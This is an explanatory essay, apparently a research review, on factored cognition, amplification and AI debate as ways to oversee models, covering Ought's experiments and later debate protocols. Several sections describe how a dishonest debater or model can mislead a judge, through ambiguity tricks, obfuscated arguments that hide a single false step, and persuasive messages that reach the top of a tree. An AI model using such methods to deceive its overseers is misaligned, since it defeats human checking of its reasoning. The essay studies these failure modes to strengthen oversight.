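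A commenter in a separate discussion used the analogy of a meeting to explain what factored cognition loses. You sit quietly until a colleague suggests something you tried last week without success, and then you speak up. Nobody had asked you whether the idea would work, because nobody knew you had anything to say about it. In this analogy, factored cognition is like presenting a report and then leaving the meeting.

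This is a better argument than the one from bureaucracies, because it identifies a mechanism. In a tree, knowledge only gets used if someone asks for it, and the person writing the subquestions often doesn't know what to ask. One possible fix is to compare every part of the problem with every other part. That takes 45 comparisons for 10 parts and 4,950 for 100, which is a lot for a company but trivial for a tree with millions of workers. But each worker has only 15 minutes to understand two parts well enough to see how they interact. More workers won't help if the interaction only makes sense to someone who has absorbed both parts in detail.

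Byrnes did not claim to have refuted factored cognition. As he understood them, even its most enthusiastic supporters were saying only that it might work and is worth trying, and he found that hard to disagree with. He just preferred to spend his own time on other things.

### Could a tree understand what its workers don't?

Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised a deeper problem before Ought ran any of its group experiments. In a critique of amplification, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2018 with Christiano's replies, he asked how a system made up of many workers with limited understanding could have a powerful understanding of its own.

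As a test, Yudkowsky asked whether any number of short-lived workers could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks. Each worker is a copy of someone smart who starts the day knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by the evening, and then stops for good. Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce its errors, and it helps to know how the slope of the error changes as the weights change. For a network with a million weights, writing this out in full takes a table with a trillion entries. Hessian-free methods use the information without building the table. Yudkowsky chose this example because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus understand the idea well enough to design anything with it.

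The only way Yudkowsky could see for the workers to succeed was to carry out the steps of a program that none of them understood. He called such a tree a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who speaks only English produces sensible replies in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating symbols. Yudkowsky pointed out that this person can't use the conversation to order the food they like, since they don't know what the symbols mean. In the same way, kind and honest workers can't keep a calculation from serving a bad purpose if they don't understand it.

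Christiano agreed that a system made of aligned parts isn't automatically aligned. He hoped to start with weak agents that don't optimise for anything harmful, combine them without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. On capability, he thought that even people with little time each would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter. He described the dispute as being about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and wanted to find simple tasks on which his intuitions differed from Yudkowsky's, then test who was right.

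Yudkowsky also questioned whether there was any reason to expect convergence. The Go program AlphaGo improves through a similar cycle, in which a search finds better moves than the network would choose alone and the network then learns to predict them. But the rules of Go determine who has won, which provides an external standard of success. The people in a tree have only their own judgment of whether their answers are improving. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for as long as they like, but he didn't consider this a strong objection.

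Ought's experiments did not test Yudkowsky's objection, so their poor results don't support it, and better results on the same tasks wouldn't have answered it. The relay players were programmers who already had most of the concepts they needed, and judging a claim about a film review doesn't require an idea that is new to the judge. The closest thing to Yudkowsky's test is Stuhlmüller's exercise from the middle of an unread textbook.

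### Do copies have the same problems as colleagues?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about alignment, was sceptical of HCH but thought that Wentworth had been too quick to apply lessons from companies to HCH trees. Dai said that economists' theories of why firms exist and where markets waste resources all depend on people having different interests. If everyone wanted the same thing, most of the inefficiency in the models would disappear, and it would be a puzzle why large hierarchical firms exist. Copies of one person working on one question have much less reason to disagree about what they want. They also provide practically unlimited free labour, so they can devote much more of it to coordination than any company can.

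Wentworth had studied the same theories and drawn a different lesson. He thought a major limit on organisations is credit assignment, or working out which contributions led to a success or failure. Economists usually treat this as a matter of incentives, but it is also a matter of information. A manufacturer uses the price of steel to judge whether steel is worth using for a given product, and would need that information even if everyone in the economy shared one goal.

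Another participant supported him with an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates had been spending hours every week negotiating over which activities were safe enough. They replaced the rules with a tax. Everyone could do as they pleased, but they estimated the risk and paid the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. Although they trusted each other to report honestly, the tax saved them a great deal of negotiation, because nobody had known how much a given walk or dinner mattered to someone else.

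Dai didn't dispute the example, but he said that conflicting interests make such problems worse by giving people a reason to misstate the price. He also said that merely laborious work is not much of an obstacle for a tree with free labour. He asked how Wentworth could know from human institutions that credit assignment would still be a serious problem without the conflict. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people that had plenty of coordination problems even though nearly everyone was on the same side. He added that people conceal evidence against their own answers partly by reflex, and that copies of people would have the same reflexes.

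The start-ups are decent evidence that goodwill isn't enough, but they don't show much about goodwill combined with unlimited labour, since no start-up has had both. Wentworth tried to address this by arguing that companies would already spend much more of their budgets on coordinators if extra coordinators helped much. But he immediately added that managers may avoid hiring people who would compete with them for influence, and he conceded that good coordinators are very expensive. Dai's question about free labour never got a full answer.

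Shah's objections were more practical. He first said that typical employees don't share their organisation's goals, whereas he imagined workers that just try to do the task. When Wentworth asked why imitations of humans would be any different, Shah said he meant a system trained to do the task at a human level, without a person's other wants. He admitted that producing such a system may be the hard part. But he expected less politics even among copies with ordinary human desires, because they are identical.

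He also argued that a tree can use a far more elaborate procedure for working together than a company can. A company has to teach its procedure to every employee, so the work of teaching it grows with the number of staff. If one model fills every position, someone only has to develop and teach the procedure once. Wentworth accepted this point but thought that it should then play a much larger role in the proposals, and that testing such procedures on people should be a high priority. He credited Ought with roughly doing that and knew of nobody else who was.

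Shah's remaining argument was that a large enough tree of workers would have strategies available that no human organisation has. If each worker can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a tree with 2^100 workers, or about 10^30. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend any bad idea by supposing that everything changes at some enormous scale. Shah agreed that size only helps if a larger group does at least slightly better than a smaller one to begin with, so this argument depends on his others.

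Shah thought a coalition of Shahs would do much better than one Shah, as long as they had time to get used to a procedure and adapt it. Wentworth imagined that copies of himself would refuse to run a bureaucracy and would instead form small teams, talk in person, post on forums and offer bounties for solving problems. He thought they would do fine. He also suspected that most people believe a society of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and that most of them are wrong. By this point the two disagreed only about whether copies can cooperate in short, isolated turns. Wentworth's teams would build up the shared understanding that Byrnes described, whereas under the factored cognition hypothesis workers can manage without it.

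### False messages that spread

Wentworth's most original argument applies even when workers coordinate well and have good intentions. Suppose a worker far down the tree ignores the question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with a persuasive argument attached. If the next worker up is persuaded, they pass the message on. A huge tree will generate many such messages, and workers higher up have to choose between them. The messages that reach the top will be the ones people are most likely to repeat, whether or not they are true.

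How serious this is depends on how often workers pass such messages on. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every worker in a tree asks 100 subquestions and one worker in 1,000 starts a stray message. If each person above passes it on with probability p, the expected number of messages reaching the top from d levels down is 0.001 × (100p)^d. With p at 0.5%, the tenth level contributes about one in a million. With p at 2%, it contributes about one, and the number doubles with every further level. The threshold is 1%, and it falls if workers ask more subquestions. This calculation assumes that all messages are equally persuasive. In reality some would be much more persuasive than others, and the problem would arise even if only those were passed on more often than the threshold.

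Yudkowsky had warned of something similar in MIRI's exchange with Christiano. He expected that a tree capable enough to search for answers its own workers approve of would find ways to manipulate them, since people with a day to think are not secure systems. Christiano agreed that well-meaning workers can start a harmful search, and that amplification works only if it can improve capability without starting one.

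One commenter asked whether frequent experiments would guard against such failures in a tree, and Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic with access to real tests. Another suggested devoting 90% or even 99% of the workers to watching for the failures, which no company could afford. Wentworth replied that the workers in the tree would have to work out how to do this, which looked about as hard as alignment. Shah accepted that selection of this kind could become a major problem for factored cognition, but he didn't think real organisations show that it alone is enough to make teams useless.

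### What changes when the workers are models

Some of the case against factored cognition is much weaker when models do the work. A model can read a ten-page document in seconds, so it would need very little time for the catching up that used whole turns in the relay. A model trained on textbooks also starts out knowing calculus, unlike the workers in Yudkowsky's test, although the same question applies to any idea that is new to the model. And one model can know both contract law and engineering, which removes the gap between many human specialists. It still doesn't know what the business owner wants, so Wentworth's lawyer remains a fair comparison for the model's relationship with its user.

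Byrnes's argument is harder to answer. Copies of a model share everything they learned in training, but not what one of them has just discovered about the problem at hand. Letting every copy read everything the others have written is an easy remedy and might produce an excellent team, but the tasks would no longer be self-contained, so the work would not be factored cognition. A supervisor who had hoped to check each small step by itself would then have to follow much more of the whole.

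Dai's point about shared interests fits amplification reasonably well, provided training produces workers that just try to answer the question. Yudkowsky doubted this, because he thought that imitating a person exactly requires more ability than the person has, and that a less exact imitation might have bad properties that nobody can detect. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he was relying on other safeguards. The point about shared interests doesn't apply to debate and factored evaluation, because their designers give the two sides opposing goals.

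Persuasive messages may be a bigger problem with models than with people. Ought's claim trees relied on one skeptical judge catching what the others had missed, but copies of one model are likely to miss the same things. If an argument fools one copy, asking more copies could add very little protection, and it would have a good chance of fooling the copy at the next level up.

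## Reading two: the test was too weak to count

Several people who ran or took part in Ought's experiments blamed the disappointing results on the choice of tasks, the software, inexperienced workers and decomposition trees that were too small. They did not conclude that hard problems are difficult to split. If they were right, the experiments of 2018 to 2020 barely tested factored cognition, and anyone who found it promising beforehand has little reason to change their mind.

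### What the participants blamed

Ben Goldhaber led the relay and wrote its software. Answering readers' questions after the results came out, he described the relay as a way to explore an unknown space. If the groups had found the puzzles easy, Ought might have gone on to hold competitions between teams to find the best strategies. They didn't, and Goldhaber couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams, the software or something else was at fault. He didn't think much could be concluded from the relay about factored cognition in general.

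He was more definite about what the players had lacked. Someone who opened a huge document with little context didn't know where to look, so he wanted software that let each player show the next one only what that person needed. He also advised people designing a strategy to start with what each part will return to whoever asked for it. In the early rounds, players had worked on the problem until they could get no further and left haphazard notes.

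The player who had encountered ten-page documents described the same problem, saying that they listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. Another reader asked whether some puzzles would become solvable if every few turns went to someone, ideally a skilled technical writer, whose only job was to organise the notes. The player remembered at least one document in which people had thought of this strategy themselves and written it down for the others.

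Better notes would not have fixed everything. The player also pointed out that finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the code, and a single bad line probably helped cause the 41-player chain to fail. The relay's organisers also cited research suggesting that explanations can do harm. People in that research could pass on only limited information about how to use a tool, and passing on a theory of why the tool worked sometimes made the next person do worse, perhaps because it stopped them from experimenting.

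Ought blamed the failures in the question-answering games on weak strategies, avoidable mistakes and trees that never finished. More skilled and careful participants could presumably improve on the first two. The size of the trees is harder to attribute to a weak test, because it follows from the rules of the game. A bigger budget would let more trees finish, but it wouldn't reduce the amount of work the method requires.

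In 2019 Stuhlmüller went further and said that the experiments up to then had been meant to get good feedback on the set-up, not to gather data about factored cognition. They were small, and the participants knew the research background, because he thought it was easy to do busywork that reveals nothing about the research question. The design changed a lot from week to week, and he thought it would have been a mistake to stop refining it at any earlier point and scale up.

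That is a sensible way to develop an experiment, and it describes the relay and the SAT sessions well, but it is less convincing for what came later. One of Ought's goals for the first half of 2019 was to reach the point where it could "gather substantial evidence on the feasibility of factored cognition", and in October 2019 it listed this goal among those it had met. The claim trees followed three months later. Ought called them exploratory too, but they were its first factored evaluation experiment with a published success rate.

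Looking back on the whole programme in August 2022, when Ought took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stuhlmüller wrote that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. Ought could have had people split up reasoning about essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, Ought couldn't easily tell whether a simpler task would have been a better test or whether the mechanism didn't work. The findings seemed brittle and unlikely to hold up in real use. Stuhlmüller has similarly asked how far disappointing results on debate come from supervising with little context, and how far from incidental choices about how people interact with the models.

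The strength of this defense depends on which form of the hypothesis it is defending. If the hypothesis is only that people can split some useful tasks, a failure on film reviews may just mean that film reviews were a bad choice. The strong form says that splitting works for any task a model can do, so its supporters can't object that the task was unsuitable, though they can still object that the decomposition tree was too small.

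### Which errors could practice mend?

The claim trees are the best place to check these explanations because Ought reviewed the mistakes one by one. It did this for the scoring rule that used the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold, and found nine false claims accepted and twelve true claims rejected. A tree can appear under several causes, so the counts for each cause overlap.

| Error | Cause | Trees | Proposed remedy |
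|---|---|---|---|
| False claim accepted | Judges overlooked missing evidence | 8 | Rebuttals in the rebutter's own words, better training |
| | Single steps were too complex | 8 | Simpler steps in larger trees, more practice |
| | Evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 | Rebuttals in the rebutter's own words, training on figurative language |
| | Claim was not necessarily false | 3 | Several people review each claim |
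| | Rebuttals were poorly chosen | 2 | Quality control |
| True claim rejected | Evidence was ambiguous or indirect | 6 | Deeper trees |
| | Claim was not clearly true | 5 | Several people review each claim |
| | Tree gave too little clear evidence | 3 | Quality control |
| | Claim was ambiguous or poorly defined | 3 | Quality control |
| | Subclaims were too specific | 3 | Quality control |

The rejected true claims fit reading two fairly well. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the twelve rejections. Ought also recorded which problems each tree had. Five of the twelve had only causes that careful preparation could remove, such as a claim whose truth was debatable. Indirect evidence was the only recorded cause for one tree. In five others, it occurred alongside a badly chosen claim or a badly built tree. The remaining tree has no recorded cause.

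The accepted false claims, which are the errors Ought most wanted to avoid, look different. Each of the nine involved missing evidence that the judges overlooked or a step that was too complex, and seven involved both. Badly chosen claims or weak rebuttals contributed to four, but never on their own, so even if Ought had reviewed every claim and rebuttal, all nine trees would still have had at least one other recorded problem.

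Practice might not have fixed those errors. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims included that the film criticised Chinese communism and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Judges found this convincing, but nothing in the argument showed that the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular. The reviewer was actually excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The rebutter couldn't point out the gap because rebuttals had to consist of quotations, and nothing in the review described a flaw in the argument.

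The rules seem to be at fault here, and Ought's remedy of letting rebutters make their own claims would probably have helped. But quotations were the only thing judges could rely on, and a dishonest rebutter who can write freely can also invent gaps in a sound argument. The method already rejected half of the true claims under this scoring rule.

Other errors came from evidence that changes its meaning in context. One expert claimed that a film was about high-school activists and quoted lines calling the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Ought described the general pattern with probabilities, where S is the false claim, q the quotation and t the full review. A judge who sees only the quotation finds the claim likely (P(S | q) > 0.6), while someone who has read the full review finds it very unlikely (P(S | q, t) < 0.1).

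Sometimes a quotation of perhaps 300 characters would have cleared things up, but the limit was 200. In other cases the relevant context was scattered over a review of around 5,000 characters. This is closer to an inherent problem, but a larger tree could have collected several hints, such as one activist being a college graduate, and given each its own step.

The hardest case for splitting is a review of a film about Ruth, a decent woman who puts up with daily rudeness until a burglary makes her snap. The reviewer describes an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver whose truck spews smoke, and a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of her novel. No single sentence conveys much about whether the film is good, yet the paragraph as a whole is positive. Ought called this a fundamental limitation of factored evaluation "with small trees" and expected larger ones to do better.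 But the factored cognition hypothesis is itself the claim that a large enough tree can recover an impression that builds up over a page, so reading two can't assume it.

Some weaknesses of the study also made the test easier. The person who wrote each claim also built its tree, worked for Ought and was told to pick claims that a two-layer tree could support well. The claims stayed close to the text, so judges didn't need long chains of inference. Some judges evaluated several steps of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded the judgments of people who said it had influenced them. These flaws are good reasons to distrust the study, but they can't explain why the method did poorly.

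### A failure that supporters expected

The best argument for reading two is a prediction Shah made before anyone had played the relay. He thought one Project Euler puzzle, about cubes, would be nearly impossible with ten minutes per player. He wrote that explaining things is difficult, even between two copies of himself when only one knows the answer. He predicted that the relay would take more than 50 times as long as he would alone. He estimated that the relay would need more than 250 hours of work, or 1,500 players, which implies about five hours for one person. His intuition was that the group would never solve the puzzle unless one player happened to be an expert who could do it all in one turn. He added that this ignored any clever strategies that might evolve, though he expected those to take a long time.

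Shah's estimate for one hard puzzle was more than five times the roughly 48 hours of work that went into the entire relay. He was more hopeful about a 45-minute puzzle, but even there he thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the earlier notes, work out the answer and leave instructions for others to write the code. In 2022, he said he would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns, even with somewhat harder puzzles. He also suspected that the players could have done much better if they had agreed on a protocol beforehand.

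Shah was hopeful about factored cognition and still expected the relay to struggle. When supporters and critics both predict a failure, the failure does little to settle their disagreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the relay has a 90% chance of failing on a hard puzzle if the hypothesis is true and a 98% chance if it is false. Someone who gave the hypothesis a 50% chance before seeing the relay fail would then give it 0.90/(0.90 + 0.98), or about 48%.

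The relay's 36 unfinished puzzles are stronger evidence against the hypothesis than a single failure, but much weaker than 36 independent failures. With these probabilities, 36 independent failures would lower belief in the hypothesis from 50% to less than 5%. But the puzzles were far from independent because they shared the same volunteers, software and ten-minute limit. If inexperience explains one unfinished puzzle, it probably explains most of the others. Many had also had only a few turns when the experiment ended.

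### What would have counted against it?

On the same numbers, the experiment was unlikely to change belief much. A success would have had a probability of 10% if the hypothesis is true and 2% if it is false, so it would have raised belief from 50% to about 83%. At even odds, though, the chance of a success was only 6%. Two days of volunteers' time is a reasonable amount to spend on a small chance of learning that much, but a research group that keeps running such experiments should still lower its confidence a little after each failure.

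Reading two can also go too far. Suppose the volunteers were so inexperienced that they would have failed equally often whether or not the hypothesis is true. Then neither a failure nor a success should change our belief in the hypothesis. Anyone who believes this about an experiment has to argue for continuing on grounds other than its result. Christiano argued for Ought on such grounds, citing the importance of the problem and what the experiments might teach along the way. Stuhlmüller did too when he said that the early experiments were for improving the set-up.

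Critics can fairly ask supporters to predict which improvement should produce which result. Ought nearly did this for claim trees. It hoped to show that accuracy rises with depth, and it named specific remedies for specific errors. If it had then built five-layer trees with reviewed claims and written rebuttals, and these had done no better than a few well-chosen quotations, blaming the workers would have been much less plausible. A clear improvement would have been good evidence for the middle form of the hypothesis, at least for tasks like judging a text.

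### Which remedies anyone tried

Ought tried some of its remedies, but not the ones that would have settled whether the test was too weak. It started giving the same step to several people, and it introduced Most Interesting Branch so that games would finish.

In October 2019, Ought planned to start with single-layer trees and produce "robust guarantees at each step along the way". The claim-tree study tested two layers, although Ought had not established such a guarantee for one. Ought had assembled a review board of ten academics to help make its experiments more rigorous, but it chose the study's scoring rule after seeing the data. It listed pre-registration, which means fixing such choices in advance, among the improvements for next time.

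Ought hadn't tried any of the remedies in the table when it published the results. It also had other ideas, such as having someone other than the tree-builder choose the claims, or starting with an even simpler task like judging arguments about arithmetic. An arithmetic version would have been a particularly useful check, because nobody could blame its errors on irony or a debatable claim. But Ought's experiments with people had already ended. The relay's organisers had also decided not to continue, so nobody found out what practised players with better software could do.

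Other researchers later tested one of the excuses, that the workers weren't good enough. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes experiments in which half of New York University's debate team argued about a story the judge had not read. The debaters could show the judge verified quotations, much as in Ought's games. The experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that has an even chance of being wrong. They tested debate with skilled participants, but nobody divided the judge's task among separate people, so they leave open whether Ought's trees would have worked with better workers.

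Evans (2020) announced the claim-tree results on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. In about 2023, Wei Dai commented on the post to ask whether this was Ought's final update on its factored cognition experiments. He didn't find the results very conclusive, and he had noticed that Ought talked about further experiments but never seemed to report any. He asked whether anyone knew what had happened and what it implied for alignment plans based on factored cognition. In August 2026, the post still showed no reply to his comment.

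The closest thing to an answer came before the question was asked, in the 2022 discussion, where Stuhlmüller said that Ought had moved to building a product partly because a real use made it easier to choose tasks worth studying. Elsewhere Stuhlmüller called Elicit, Ought's research assistant, the natural continuation of the experiments with people, now that language models could do the work. These statements explain what happened, but not what the human experiments implied. Someone in the discussion also asked whether anyone else was still researching factored cognition. Ought first said it wasn't sure, and Stuhlmüller then named three people interested in working on it: Sam Bowman at New York University, Alex Gray at OpenAI and Jonathan Uesato at DeepMind.

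## Reading three: the obstacle is arguments that hide their errors

If weak workers and clumsy rules caused Ought's trouble, improving both should remove it. At OpenAI, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tried this with debate. They used debaters who knew some physics, screened their judges, and rewrote the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win. In *Debate update* (2020), they reported that these changes stopped one trick after another, until they found one they couldn't stop. That trick can work even when nobody is careless, and they thought it might limit amplification as well as debate.

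### Tricks that better rules could stop

The debates were about physics problems that are harder than they look, such as how the water level changes when icebergs containing different things melt. Two people who had thought a lot about physics defended different answers before a judge who had not. This resembled Ought's games with a malicious expert, but was easier to run because it needed only two debaters and a judge. The first judges, hired online, were often inattentive. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who got five out of five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

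At first the debaters could write whatever they liked, and the dishonest one dodged criticism by pretending it was about something else or by claiming there was a mistake in the honest argument. A judge who can't follow the physics can't tell which accusation to pursue, but the debaters can. So under the new rules each side broke its answer into claims, and a debater could give up a small part of their score to choose which claim the debate turned to next. A debater who pursues a real mistake eventually exposes it and wins those points back, but keeps losing points if the mistake is imaginary.

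Another trick relied on ambiguity. One debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of the argument and the ice plus its air bubble in another. Each part looked fine to a judge who saw only that part. The remedy, called cross-examination, is to save a copy of the debater when they make a statement and ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which meaning will later be convenient. People can't be copied, so in the experiments a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

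Even the scoring rule had to be fixed. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever put more probability on the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano switched to a rule that scores the size of the error. With logarithmic scoring, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points compared with saying 98% when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, an average loss of about 0.09.

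These repairs partly support reading two, because some apparent failures of debate or splitting are due to a bad rule that someone can replace.

### The trick that survived

Suppose a dishonest debater splits a false conclusion into 100 subclaims, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater may have solved the problem another way and be certain that there is a mistake, but the debate can only continue into one subclaim. If the honest debater picks at random, they find the mistake 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, the judge examines a true statement and sees no reason to doubt the argument.

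Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. The judge can't solve the problem by distrusting any argument whose opponent insists it has a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument with 100 true subclaims. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, one debater who calls it sound, and another who says it contains a flaw they can't locate. If the dishonest argument has one false subclaim in 100, the judge would have to check 95 of them to have a 95% chance of finding the false one, so the debate would save almost no work.

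Such arguments are easy to construct, at least in logic. Someone defending a false claim F can pick a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then assert that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, the first assertion is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because F is false. Exactly one assertion is wrong, and anyone who can't tell whether A is true doesn't know which. The defender can then split each assertion in two the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After seven rounds there are 128 assertions, and still only one is false.

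Informally, the dishonest debater keeps choosing subclaims that sound like what an honest debater would say and that have about a 50% chance of being true if the main answer is wrong. Eventually the dishonest debater is either defending something true or has collected enough convenient falsehoods to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano thought they could use this strategy on every physics question they had studied.

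Barnes and Christiano also gave a cruder example using RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody is known to have found those primes. An honest debater can prove that the number has prime factors smaller than itself by running a standard test and proving that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater claims that there is no such factor below some number X, and none above X either. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool anyone, because the two arguments look so different. They were more worried about the physics arguments. They drew up two honest ones, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. At the bottom of the tree, the largest disagreement between the two sides was about 100% against 96%, and the judge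 often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

A reader of the post suggested that the honest debater could change the subject and argue that the whole argument looks suspicious. The reply was that this is the obvious next step but may not work. An expert may be suspicious because they have done many physics problems and noticed that this approach tends to get messy. That is a good reason for the expert, but a judge who has done no physics problems can't check it.

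The logic of the problem is solid, but there is less evidence that people can exploit it at will. Barnes said on the podcast AXRP in April 2021 that her team had not robustly shown this in experiments. They had written and reviewed a number of these arguments and concluded that someone who practised would probably get good at writing them, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. She was pessimistic, but didn't think others necessarily needed to be.

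### Why amplification has the same problem

The problem also applies to amplification, even though nobody there is trying to win. The counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes subquestions the model can't answer. The model answers them anyway, and its guesses look like its other answers. According to a short comment in the discussion of the post, one can't always distinguish a tree that went wrong in this way from a good one without unpacking the whole tree. The commenter also promised a longer post, but a later reader couldn't find one and asked whether this problem was the main reason that interest in amplification had declined.

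This weakens the defence that the size of the tree doesn't matter because nobody runs the whole tree. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano suspected that size does matter. We may be able to trust an argument only if it is small compared with the computation used in training, or robust enough to stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

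This doesn't refute the factored cognition hypothesis. In their version, much of what a model knows has some argument, perhaps an enormous one, whose every step a person can understand. Such arguments may still exist, but obfuscated arguments make a good one hard to recognise. Wentworth doubted that a tree of workers would find the right answer, whereas here the tree may well contain it and the supervisor still can't tell that it's right.

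This is also why better workers and better software wouldn't remove the problem. The honest debater in the example already knows that the conclusion is false, but nobody has located the mistake, so clearer notes can't record where it is. More skilled debaters might be better at hiding mistakes as well as finding them. Barnes and Christiano traced the difficulty to a gap between knowing and explaining. Experts can be 90% sure of something, for good reasons, much more often than they can write out an argument that a layperson can verify step by step.

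Reading three doesn't explain Ought's own results, however. The claim trees were small enough for judges to rate every step, and the judges missed flaws because they misread or overlooked material they had been shown. Obfuscated arguments are a predicted obstacle for the much larger trees Ought would have built next if it had succeeded.

### Imitative generalisation and Christiano's change of direction

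Barnes and Christiano worked from a rough distinction between knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning, which debate and amplification can check, and knowledge that comes from noticing patterns in data. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked on millions of training examples, even though the model retains little detail about most of them. To defend the rule, a debater would have to defend the rule's record on all of those examples, which is hopeless.

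Their proposed complement was imitative generalisation, also called learning the prior. Barnes explained it on AXRP with pictures of dogs. Suppose every husky in the labelled pictures happens to be standing in snow. An ordinary image classifier may learn that snow means husky, and then fail on a husky standing on grass. In imitative generalisation, the computer searches for a set of written instructions, z, that people can use to label the pictures. People judge how plausible z is before seeing any labels, and how well it predicts each label y from its picture x. The search then looks for the z with the highest total:

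log P(z) + the sum over all pictures of log P(y | x, z)

People judge both probabilities. "Label it a husky if there is snow" fits the labelled pictures as well as "label it a husky if it looks like a fluffy wolf", but people who know roughly what dogs are would find the first rule much less plausible. They then use the instructions they judge most probable to label new pictures, and a model learns to imitate their labels. Labelling unfamiliar pictures therefore relies on human judgment about what is reasonable, rather than on whichever rule a neural network learns most easily.

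This approach still depends on factored cognition. For anything more interesting than the dog example, z would be far too long for one person to read, and Barnes expected people to need amplification or debate to evaluate it. She also said that researchers had no version that seemed likely to work. The hard part is representing z in a form that people can understand and that a computer can search as easily as it trains a neural network.

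By then, Barnes had stopped working on debate, and she said Christiano was starting his own research organisation to think about this kind of problem. He explained his reasons most directly in a post he wrote with her, which says that the question of when to trust a model's generalisation is "probably better investigated through ML experiments or theoretical research" than through experiments on people. Less than eighteen months earlier, he had defended Ought's experiments with people as one of the most promising projects in alignment. His change of direction is evidence that he no longer expected such experiments to settle the main difficulty, but not much evidence that he thought hard problems can't be split.

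### Proofs for debaters with limited time

The original theorem about debate assumed perfect play, which can require unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, Bob can reliably name the half that Alice has miscounted only if he can count the primes himself. Barnes and Christiano asked which problems debate can still cover if the debaters have limited time. The answer was MA, roughly the class of problems whose answers have a proof short enough to write out in full and check. They had hoped for PSPACE, or even more with cross-examination.

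In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a protocol called doubly-efficient debate, which limits the honest debater's time as well as the judge's. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, explain that when the protocol is applied to a decomposition tree, the human has to answer only one question, however large the tree is. The remaining work still grows with the size of the tree. With 100 subclaims at each step and three levels of splitting, there are a million claims at the bottom. The protocol therefore saves a great deal of human effort when a model can write out the whole tree, but it doesn't let debaters vouch for a tree they have never fully explored.

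*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up from June 2024, explored a way round this. A debater who has to generate hard subproblems might be able to build a "trapdoor" into them, meaning a solution the debater already knows. For example, someone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the result, which are hard for anyone else to find. The post promised examples where this works and others where it fails.

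### What prover-estimator debate proves

A year later, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented a protocol that deals with half of the problem. Irving was by then at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the new protocol, Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the second debater, estimates how likely each one is to be true, given that the earlier ones are. He no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that subclaim, and Alice scores if she has correctly predicted the direction of Bob's error.

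Take the argument with 100 subclaims and one hidden falsehood, and suppose that Alice is the one lying. Bob knows that exactly one subclaim is false and has no idea which. He can put the first at 99/100 and the second, if the first is true, at 98/99. He continues in this way until the last, which he puts at 0, because if the other 99 are true then the last must be the false one. These numbers multiply to 0, which matches his estimate for the conclusion. Alice can score only by knowing more than Bob about where the falsehood is, and she doesn't know either. (Barnes and Christiano had already used the same kind of conditional estimate to deal with arguments whose parts depend on each other.)

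In general, Bob may not be able to calculate such neat numbers, but the difficult part of the proof shows that he can still efficiently find estimates that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. On average, a lying Alice therefore does no better than guessing and earns a reward of about zero. This guarantee, called soundness, assumes that Bob has similar abilities and computing power to Alice. It would fail if she were a much stronger model or could hide her thoughts from him, as Irving confirmed in the comments.

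The other half is completeness, which means that an honest Alice can win. This requires an extra assumption called stability. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true and Bob is lying. He gives each subclaim a 95.5% probability, only 4.5 percentage points too low. But 0.955^100 is about 0.01, so he can consistently say that the conclusion is almost certainly false. Alice may know that he is wrong about the conclusion and still find no subclaim on which he is badly wrong.

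In a stable argument, small errors don't build up like this. Brown-Cohen and Irving give an example in which believing each subclaim with 90% probability should lead one to believe the main claim with 95% probability. Three independent pieces of evidence would meet this standard if any two were enough to establish the conclusion, since at 90% each, the chance that at least two hold up is about 97%. The scoring forces Alice to argue this way. The stakes rise by a factor r each round, so the round in which Bob's lie is finally checked against the truth counts for more than all the earlier rounds combined. For estimates to be off by up to 0.1 without affecting the outcome, r has to be at least 10.

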